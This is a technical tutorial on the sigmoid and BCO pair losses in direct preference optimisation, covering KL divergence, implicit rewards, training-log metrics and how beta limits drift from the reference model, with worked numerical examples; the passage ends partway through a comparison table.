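# The sigmoid and BCO pair losses in direct preference optimisation, and how beta limits drift from the reference model

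## Preference pairs, the reference model and the KL penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its responses, and fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons with a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the comparisons, the assumption about how they arise, and a coefficient, beta (β), that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

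### Log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain. Generation consists of drawing a token from that distribution, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token, the form that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

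log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, yₜ its token at position t, and π the model. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the response is "blue" followed by a full stop. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and then the full stop 0.5, the response has probability 0.30 and log-probability −0.51 − 0.69 = −1.20. We use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Adding log-probabilities also avoids multiplying many probabilities together, which can give a number so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of −139 nats and a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁰.

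Because every extra token makes the sum more negative, a raw log-probability is a poor measure of a response's quality. DPO instead measures how much the log-probability has changed from a fixed baseline, which requires two models. The policy is the language model being tuned (in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The reference model is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before tuning. That copy is the default in the widely used implementation documented in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses in the training data as the reference. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses to bring the reference closer to the data.

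The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If tuning raises the probability of "blue" from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves that of the full stop unchanged, the log-probability of the response rises from −1.20 to −0.92 and its log-ratio is 0.29 nats. The policy is then 1.33 times as likely as the reference to produce the response. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every log-ratio starts at zero.

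The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The sample pair in Hugging Face's documentation completes "The sky is" with "blue" as chosen and "green" as rejected. In the standard procedure, a human annotator reads two responses from the instruction-tuned model and picks the better one. The label records only which response the annotator preferred, not how much better it was or whether either response was good.

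### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from such labels to a score, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) gives the second form. The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the rewards are equal, each response has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. When they differ by 1, 2 or 4, the probability for the higher-reward response is 0.73, 0.88 or 0.98. Even if annotators behave exactly as the model assumes, some labels should therefore favour the lower-reward response, including about one in eight when the difference is 2.

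Fitting this formula to the pairs by maximum likelihood gives a reward model. The fit minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) averaged over the data. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, because the loss depends only on their difference. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation, but one number per response cannot represent circular preferences, where judges favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

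### KL divergence

The log-ratio describes one response. To say how far the policy as a whole has moved, RLHF uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all responses y

If a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", but it is not a true distance because it depends on the order of its arguments.

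Swapping the policy and the reference model gives the forward KL, which averages the reversed log ratio over responses drawn from the reference model. In the example, it is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. The formula above is the reverse KL, which is what "KL divergence" means in RLHF unless otherwise specified.

The two directions can give very different values in extreme cases. If the policy's probability for the second response falls to zero, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, while the forward KL becomes infinite. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the reverse KL is 2.76 nats and the forward KL only 0.69. Reverse KL therefore penalises the policy heavily for producing output that the reference would almost never produce, but only lightly for dropping output that the reference produces often. *The Probabilistic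 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard terms, calling forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates its probability.

The sum over all responses is too large to compute for a real model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. Software instead estimates the reverse KL by sampling. It generates responses from the policy, adds up each response's token log-probabilities under both models, subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's, and averages the differences. The log-ratio of a single sample can be negative, even though the true average cannot. Rare samples with very large log-ratios can also make the estimate noisy, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) identifies as a source of unstable training.

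### The penalised objective

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation E runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy, and the KL term is likewise an average over prompts. The first term is the average reward and the second is the KL penalty. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", and the image of a price is apt, since β converts nats of divergence into units of reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually applies the charge response by response, subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward model's score.

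To see the effect in the two-response example, let the better response have reward 1 and the worse one reward 0, with the reference model again assigning each a probability of 0.5. The last three columns give the objective's value for three candidate policies.

| Policy's probability of the better response | KL (nats) | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
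| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −0.39 |

At β = 0.1, the most extreme of the three policies scores highest. At β = 1, the middle one does, and at β = 2, the unchanged reference model does. The size of β matters only relative to the rewards, so doubling both β and every reward would not change the ranking.

### Reasons for the penalty

The main reason for the KL penalty is that the reward model is an approximation, fitted to responses from the reference model or something close to it, and the policy moves away from that region as training proceeds. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* makes this mismatch explicit by distinguishing the responses drawn from π_ref, on which the reward model is fitted, from those drawn from π, which it scores during optimisation. Nothing guarantees that its errors stay small on the responses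 from π. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a network that compares responses directly, and adopts a KL penalty for the same reason.

Optimisation then tends to exploit the errors, and a policy can reach a high score with text that no human would prefer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes nonsensical output as the typical result. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. These are cases of over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while true quality falls. The penalty counts heavily against such responses when the reference model would hardly ever have produced them.

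The KL penalty does not correct errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge", because a model trained on a wrong reward still maximises that reward, even when it is kept close to the reference model. That seems right, and it means the penalty protects only to the extent that models close to the reference model are safe.

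A second reason to limit drift is to preserve what the model could already do. Preference data cover a narrow range of prompts, and training on them can damage skills those prompts don't use. The best evidence that drift matters here comes from 2026 experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert summarises. Across several kinds of reinforcement learning and supervised training, loss of performance on earlier tasks correlated strongly with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model (R² = 0.96), even though the researchers measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. They used the forward KL, so the result may not carry over to the reverse KL in the RLHF objective. The experiments show that models which drift less forget less, but not that a penalty term will keep drift small in a given training run.

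The third reason is variety. Without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the responses with the highest reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses an identity that shows what the penalty adds:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y | x) · log π_ref(y | x)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. Subtracting the KL divergence therefore favours policies that spread their probability widely and produce responses to which the reference model gives high probability. The optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, but this guarantee is weak. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the exact optimum gives the worse response a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a policy that drops half of the reference model's output has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats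 from that model.

Whether the penalty helps depends on the setting. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it preserves diversity when the base model is already capable, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat, and that it can hold back learning when the base model is weak. Several groups that train models to reason have removed it, including Hu and colleagues (2025), who scaled up reasoning performance using rewards from fixed rules and no KL term. Such rules stay accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the first and strongest reason for the penalty largely disappears. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty for stability and variety, but found that it came to dominate the loss late in training, so it periodically replaced the reference model with a newer one. Human preference data provide no such fixed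 rules, and Lambert describes a KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026.

### From the objective to DPO

DPO targets the same penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the log-ratio, multiplied by β, can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so training needs only the pairs, the policy and the frozen reference model. This removes the reward model, the sampling loop and the explicit KL term, but β remains as a multiplier inside the loss.

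Other researchers have since proposed different losses that use the same inputs. The DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, offers 15 losses through a single setting, with β at 0.1 by default. The default, "sigmoid", is the original DPO loss and fits the Bradley-Terry model to each pair. The "bco_pair" option, from Binary Classifier Optimization, trains a classifier to label chosen responses 1 and rejected responses 0.

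## The sigmoid loss, step by step

Rafailov and colleagues derived the sigmoid loss by solving the penalised objective exactly for an arbitrary reward, then rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### The optimal policy

Take one prompt x and suppose every response has a known reward r. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from the policy, so they combine into one:

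maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Writing r/β as log exp(r/β) then brings everything under a single logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is positive, but its sum over all responses is generally not 1. Call that sum Z(x) and divide by it:

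Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the minimum is where the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π = π_opt. This optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the two-response example of the previous section, with rewards 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.5 and β = 1, the products are 1.36 and 0.50. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.86, gives optimal probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. This policy scores 0.62 on the objective, against 0.53 for the best of the three candidates in the earlier table. A response with a reference probability of zero would still have an optimal probability of zero, however high its reward.

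For a real model the formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) runs over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, the log-ratio of the better response is log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log Z is 0.62, which add up to its reward of 1. The awkward term is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The chosen and the rejected response answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels:

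P(chosen over rejected) = σ( β · log-ratio of chosen − β · log-ratio of rejected )

*From Approximation to Emergence* identifies this cancellation as the algebraic reason that DPO doesn't need an explicit reward model. The cancellation works only when both answers are to the same prompt, because comparing answers to different prompts would leave the difference of two unknown Z terms.

The last step puts the policy in training in place of π_opt and fits it by maximum likelihood, as one would fit a reward model. For each pair,

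loss = −log σ(gap), where gap = β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

and training minimises the average over the dataset. β times a response's log-ratio is its implicit reward, and the gap is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, show that this is also the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a two-way classifier, whose task is to pick out the chosen response and whose labels express complete certainty.

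The formula has no term for the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues describe the constraint as implicitly integrated through the reference model. If a reward is defined as β times any policy's log-ratio, then Z(x) equals 1 and that policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for that reward. So even a policy very far from the reference model is optimal for some reward, one with very large values. The loss recovers the intended optimum if the fitted implicit rewards match the true rewards on every response, up to a constant per prompt, but a finite set of pairs cannot guarantee this match.

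### One pair, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, and that partway through training the two models assign these log-probabilities:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −118 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −110 | −115 | −5 | −0.5 |

The reward gap is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. The model's implied probability for the human label is σ(0.7) = 0.668, and the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has an implied probability of 0.5 and a loss of log 2 = 0.693, regardless of the responses or β.

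The policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response and 1/148 as likely to produce the rejected one. It is still about 20 times (e³) as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one, but the reference model was about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely to do so, and the loss falls as the policy narrows this gap. Without the reference term, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the loss could reward responses merely because the base model already gave them a high probability.

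Software usually does the subtractions in a different order. It computes the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one under the policy (−3) and under the reference model (−10), then subtracts the second result from the first to get 7. Multiplying by β gives the same 0.7. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and store them. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

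### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the frozen reference model contributes nothing to the gradient. For one pair it is therefore

∇loss = −β · σ(−gap) · ( ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) )

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this direction, which pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, with the same coefficient on both. The pair is weighted by σ(−gap), the probability of the wrong ordering under the current implicit rewards. In the worked example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.33, so the full coefficient, including β, has fallen from 0.05 to 0.033.

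| Reward gap | Difference in log-ratios at β = 0.1 (nats) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| −0.7 | −7 | 1.103 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

A pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin thus has little further effect, and most of the gradient comes from pairs whose implicit rewards contradict the label. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate, which suggests that the weight matters in practice. Because the weight never reaches zero, training keeps widening the reward gap even for correctly ranked pairs, though more and more slowly.

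The weighting has a drawback when labels are noisy. If the true reward difference is 2 and the policy has learned that gap, the 12% or so of labels that favour the worse response each get a weight of 0.88, more than seven times the weight of a correct label. With many labels for the same pair, the 88% with weight 0.12 balance the 12% with weight 0.88, and the gap settles at 2, as it should. With a single label, no other label for that pair offsets it, so widening the gap in that label's direction always lowers the loss a little further.

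### What the loss leaves free

Adding the same amount to both log-ratios does not change their difference, so the gap, the loss and the weight also stay the same. Subtracting 4 nats from each log-ratio in the worked example gives −2 and −9. The loss is still 0.403, but the policy is now only about a seventh as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Asadi and colleagues reach the same conclusion by observing that a target gap gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. The two probabilities can keep falling together towards zero indefinitely, but they can rise together only until their sum reaches 1.

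It may seem odd that the chosen response can lose probability when the gradient contains a term that pushes it up. The explanation is that the two responses share the model's parameters. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on this pair alone changes them in proportion to

chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²

The product g_c · g_r measures how much a change that affects one response also affects the other. Suppose ‖g_c‖² is 1, ‖g_r‖² is 4 and the product is 1.5. The chosen log-probability then changes by −0.5 units and the rejected one by −2.5, so both responses become less likely even though the gap widens and the loss falls. Such overlap is plausible when the two responses share much of their wording, and Guo and colleagues list similarity between the paired responses among the explanations other researchers have proposed.

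Because the loss uses logarithms, lowering a response's log probability also moves less probability than raising it by the same amount. Cutting the rejected response from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 nats to the difference and moves only 0.009 of probability. Raising a chosen response from 0.01 to 0.1 adds the same 2.3 nats but takes 0.09 of probability from other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the policy can satisfy the objective by driving the rejected probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. If the sum of the two probabilities falls, the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair, and the pair's loss doesn't measure how good those responses are.

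In theory, comparisons that covered every response would determine the absolute probabilities as well as the relative ones. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among all rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt, exactly one has the form of β times a log-ratio. This is because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so it cannot raise or lower every log-ratio by the same amount. But a preference dataset may have only two of the astronomical number of possible responses to a prompt, and the probabilities of the unlabelled ones can change to offset any shift in those two.

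Guo and colleagues rewrite the loss, averaged over all possible pairs of responses, as a preference term plus a regulariser that needs no labels. When every response can appear in a pair, the regulariser is zero only if the policy equals the reference model. Ordinary DPO in effect evaluates the regulariser on the labelled pairs alone, where it again depends only on the gap.

With the full regulariser restored, any optimal policy would multiply the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same constant. It would multiply the probabilities of favoured responses by more than that constant and those of disfavoured responses by less. This diagnosis is convincing because it shows that more accurate preference labels would not by themselves remove the freedom. The diagnosis doesn't directly provide a remedy, since the full regulariser requires a sum over all responses.

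Training unavoidably lowers some implicit rewards. *From r to Q* (2024) starts from the identity that the implicit reward, averaged over responses from the reference model, equals −β times the forward KL. This average is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. In the previous section's example, where the policy moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the average log-ratio under the reference model is −0.51 nats even though the better response became more likely. If developers first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble its own output, so their average reward should fall too.

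In the same paper, researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, and the results fit the argument. With supervised fine-tuning before DPO, both implicit rewards fell while the gap between them grew. Without it, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero. The experiment covers only one model and one task, and the identity strictly applies only to the reference model's own responses. Where the chosen response is the better of two samples, a policy could in principle raise its reward and lower the rest. The identity also does not limit how far the rewards can fall, so it cannot show that a large fall is harmless.

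### Reading the training log

The loss alone cannot reveal a common shift, but the implicit rewards can. Hugging Face's trainer records four averages that together describe what has happened to the pairs:

- rewards/chosen, the implicit reward of the chosen responses.
- rewards/rejected, the same for the rejected responses.
- rewards/margins, the reward gap.
- rewards/accuracies, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

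For the worked pair, the logged values would be a chosen reward of 0.2, a rejected reward of −0.5, a gap of 0.7 and an accuracy of 1. After the shift of 4 nats, the rewards would be −0.2 and −0.9, but the gap and accuracy would be unchanged, so a developer who watches only those two will miss the shift. A negative chosen reward means that, on average, the policy gives the chosen responses a lower log-probability than the reference model does. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the gap grows is called likelihood displacement. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the gap typically widens because the rejected responses become less probable, not because the chosen ones become more probable.

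Published model cards show the pattern in results on held-out pairs. One is the card of *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a model that had supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Another is the card of Zephyr-7B-beta, reproduced in *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2*. The "beta" in that name is a version label, not the coefficient.

| Metric | *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* | *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.547 | 0.750 |
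| Chosen reward | −0.86 | −4.52 |
| Rejected reward | −1.53 | −8.32 |
| Reward gap | 0.66 | 3.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The first model's average gap is close to the worked pair's 0.7, but its chosen reward is negative instead of positive. In both models, the rejected responses fell about 1.8 times as far as the chosen ones, a ratio that does not depend on β. Dividing a reward by β gives the change in log-probability in nats, so rewards from runs with different values of β can't be used directly to compare how far the log-probabilities moved.

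Zephyr-7B-beta's loss is higher than the 0.693 at which training starts, although the model ranks 78% of the pairs correctly and has a wide average gap. A single pair with a gap of 3.80 would have a loss of only 0.02. The average loss is much higher because a badly misranked pair's loss grows almost in proportion to its gap, while a correctly ranked pair's loss can fall by at most 0.693 from its starting value. If the correctly ranked pairs contributed nothing, the other 22% would need an average loss of 3.4 to produce the reported figure. The policy now produces wide gaps in both directions, and the loss added by its wide mistakes outweighs the reduction from correctly ranked pairs. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts narrow and wide mistakes equally.

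The log-probabilities, which the trainer records as logps/chosen and logps/rejected, are harder to interpret. They depend on the length and wording of the responses, so they can jump between training batches for reasons unrelated to learning. They are informative on a fixed evaluation set, where the reference model's log-probabilities stay constant, so any change in logps/chosen is a change in the average log-ratio.

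A falling chosen reward is a reason to check the model's output, but it does not prove that training has damaged the model. Lambert notes that the practical effect of displacement is not well known. All of these metrics are computed on responses in the dataset, so they cannot replace a KL estimate from the policy's own samples.

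## The BCO pair loss, and where it departs from the sigmoid loss

The sigmoid loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it does not change when both fall by the same amount. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) compares each reward separately with a threshold, so its loss can change when the two rewards move together. Jung, Han and colleagues proposed BCO in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (April 2024) for feedback that contains no pairs, since users of a chat service typically rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They published a revised version at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

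### Two classifications per pair

A binary classifier estimates the probability that an item belongs to class 1. It usually computes a number, the logit, and passes it through the sigmoid function. In BCO the logit is the response's implicit reward r minus a threshold δ, the reward shift. Chosen responses have the label 1 and rejected responses the label 0. The standard cross-entropy loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a response with label 1 and −log σ(δ − r) for one with label 0, so for a pair

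BCO pair loss = −log σ(r_chosen − δ) − log σ(δ − r_rejected)

The classifier computes its logit from the policy and the reference model, with no separate network, so training it means changing the policy. Each term of the loss involves only one response, so the same loss works on unpaired ratings.

The worked pair from the previous section had implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.5, a gap of 0.7 and a sigmoid loss of 0.403. With δ at zero, the BCO loss is 0.598 for the chosen response plus 0.474 for the rejected one, or 1.072 in total. At the start of training, when both rewards are zero, the BCO loss is 2 log 2 = 1.386. Lowering both log-ratios by 4 nats changes the rewards to −0.2 and −0.9. The sigmoid loss stays at 0.403, but the BCO loss rises to 1.139.

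### Why the loss bounds the sigmoid loss

Let a = r_chosen − δ and b = δ − r_rejected. These are the distances by which the two responses lie on the correct side of the threshold, and they are negative for a response on the wrong side. Their sum is the reward gap, because δ cancels. Since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^−z), the two losses are

BCO pair loss = log( (1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b) ) = log( 1 + e^−gap + e^−a + e^−b )

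sigmoid loss = log( 1 + e^−gap )

The extra terms e^−a and e^−b are always positive, so the BCO loss is larger than the sigmoid loss for any value of δ. Jung and colleagues call the sum of these terms the error term. For the worked pair with δ at zero, the sigmoid loss is log 1.497, the error term is 1.425, and the BCO loss is log(1.497 + 1.425) = log 2.922 = 1.072.

The first version of the paper misprints this step, placing the two extra terms outside the logarithm. As printed, the expansion would give the worked pair a BCO loss of 0.403 − 1.425 = −1.022, which is below the sigmoid loss and contradicts the bound. The revised version corrects the expansion, and the bound then holds.

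A low BCO loss therefore guarantees a low sigmoid loss, but this is only useful late in training. For example, a BCO loss of 1.072 implies a sigmoid loss below 1.072, but the untrained policy's sigmoid loss is already lower, at 0.693. Jung and colleagues also list as a limitation that minimising an upper bound may not minimise the loss beneath it.

### The best threshold for a single pair

For a given pair, changing δ leaves the gap alone and changes only the error term. Two positive numbers add up to at least twice the square root of their product, so

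e^−a + e^−b ≥ 2 · √(e^−a · e^−b) = 2 · e^(−gap/2)

with equality only when a = b. The two responses are then equally far from the threshold, which means that δ is the midpoint of their rewards, (r_chosen + r_rejected)/2. For the worked pair the midpoint is −0.15, and the loss there is 1.067, slightly below the 1.072 at δ = 0.

Putting the minimum back into the loss gives a perfect square inside the logarithm:

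log( 1 + 2e^(−gap/2) + e^−gap ) = log( (1 + e^(−gap/2))² ) = −2 log σ(gap/2)

If each pair's threshold were the midpoint of its two rewards, the BCO loss would depend only on the gap between them, and it would ignore a fall common to both rewards, as the sigmoid loss does. BCO is therefore sensitive to absolute reward levels only because its threshold does not follow each pair.

For any other threshold, let d be the distance between the pair's midpoint and δ. The loss is then

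log( 1 + e^−gap + e^(−gap/2) · (e^d + e^−d) )

| Reward gap | Sigmoid loss | BCO, d = 0 | BCO, d = 1 | BCO, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.403 | 1.067 | 1.301 | 1.917 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.254 | 0.362 | 0.711 |

At β = 0.1, a distance of 1 corresponds to 10 nats of log-probability. For a fixed gap, BCO penalises a pair whose rewards both rise above the threshold δ as heavily as one whose rewards both fall below it, provided their midpoints are the same distance from δ. It therefore does not generally favour a more probable chosen response. The penalty weakens as the gap widens. Moving the midpoint from δ to 1 unit away adds 0.234 to the loss at a gap of 0.7, but only 0.108 at a gap of 4.

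The error term can be large even when the two losses are close, because it is inside the logarithm. For a misranked pair with a gap of −4 and δ midway between the two rewards, the error term is 14.8, but the BCO loss of 4.25 is only 0.24 above the sigmoid loss. With δ at this midpoint, the difference between the losses is largest when the gap is zero, where it equals log 2.

### A wider target for the gap

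The midpoint formula also shows that the two losses push towards different gaps. When δ is at each pair's midpoint, the BCO pair loss halves the gap inside the sigmoid, which has the same effect as halving β. The BCO pair loss at β = 0.1 is then exactly twice the sigmoid loss at β = 0.05.

In the previous section's example of a pair with many labels, about 88% of the labels favour the better response, and the sigmoid loss is lowest at the true reward difference of 2. BCO instead fits the probability that each response carries the label 1, which is 0.88 for the better response and 0.12 for the worse one. The logits of these probabilities are +2 and −2, so the BCO loss is lowest at a reward difference of 4. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios then differ by 40 nats instead of 20.

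This example also illustrates the limitation of minimising an upper bound. The average sigmoid loss over those noisy labels is 0.495 at a gap of 4, compared with 0.365 at a gap of 2, so minimising the bound has produced a policy that is overconfident by the standard of the sigmoid loss. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair and most runs stop early, so a real policy may not settle at either gap. Still, a developer who switches from one loss to the other without changing β also changes the target gap.

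### One threshold for many pairs

In practice, BCO uses a single δ for the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues set it halfway between the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and track it with an exponential moving average, which gives recent batches more weight. On paired data, this δ is an average of the pairs' midpoints. They prove that the midpoint is best only for a single pair, so for a varied dataset the average is a sensible approximation rather than the exact minimiser.

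The effect of sharing the threshold can be seen in two pairs, one with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 and the other with rewards of −1.5 and −2.5. Both have a gap of 1 and a sigmoid loss of 0.313. The shared δ is −1, so both responses in the first pair are above the threshold and both in the second are below it. Each pair has a BCO loss of 1.175. If both midpoints were at −1 and the gaps were unchanged, each loss would fall to 0.948, so BCO pushes the first pair's rewards down and the second pair's up.

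This pull in effect adds an assumption about the data, that a chosen response to one prompt should score above a rejected response to a different prompt. The sigmoid loss never makes that comparison, and its derivation relies on avoiding it, because the implicit reward at the optimum equals the true reward minus β · log Z(x), a term that differs between prompts. This term is a kind of average of the rewards of the reference model's responses, weighted towards the highest. A response with a positive implicit reward is therefore better than this average for its prompt.

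With thumbs-up ratings, the label 1 may roughly mean that a response is good in absolute terms. In a preference pair, it means only that the response was preferred to one alternative. If both responses are poor, the ideal policy should make both less probable, but BCO still trains the model to score the better one above the shared threshold. If both are excellent, it trains the model to score the worse one below the threshold. The anchor is useful to the extent that chosen responses are good in absolute terms, and a preference dataset doesn't record whether they are.

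Sharing δ also doesn't stop the overall level of the rewards from drifting. If every reward in the dataset falls by 1, the average falls by 1 too, and once δ has fallen by the same amount, every BCO loss returns to its earlier value. BCO with a moving δ resists one pair falling relative to the others, but it places no lasting limit on how far all the pairs fall together.

Such a fall is likely in practice. As the previous section explained, the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses equals −β times the forward KL. Jung and colleagues reason that after supervised fine-tuning on the preference data, the dataset's responses resemble the reference model's own. δ, which they define as the average implicit reward over both responses in each pair, should then approximate the same quantity. With β = 0.1, a forward KL of 20 nats would put δ at about −2. The approximation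 is rough, especially for the rejected responses, which developers usually leave out of the fine-tuning.

The same reasoning suggests that fixing δ at zero should hold the model closer to its reference. Jung and colleagues found this when they trained one version with a moving δ and one with δ at zero. With δ at zero, the forward KL settled at a low level, while with a moving δ it reached about the same level as with the sigmoid loss. In a separate run on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, the moving δ also kept the error term smaller. Jung and colleagues conjecture that a suitable shift makes the trained model more like one trained with the sigmoid loss, and they report that this model also performs better.

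The mathematics supports this conjecture, since a moving δ restores much of the freedom that a fixed one removes. The KL result is less informative than it looks. Jung and colleagues estimated the forward KL from log-ratios, following the argument about average rewards. Fixing δ at zero directly penalises pairs whose average reward moves away from zero, so the loss comes close to optimising for a low estimate. A low estimate does not establish that the model's own samples stayed close to the reference, which the reverse KL measures.

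### Two policies that the sigmoid loss cannot tell apart

An example with three possible responses shows where probability can go when the chosen and rejected responses lose it. The reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.5, the rejected one 0.4 and a third, unlabelled response 0.1. The table compares two policies at β = 0.1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen | 0.05 | 0.8911 |
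| Probability of rejected | 0.0005 | 0.0089 |
| Probability of other | 0.9495 | 0.1 |
| Chosen reward | −0.230 | 0.058 |
| Rejected reward | −0.668 | −0.381 |
| Reward gap | 0.438 | 0.438 |
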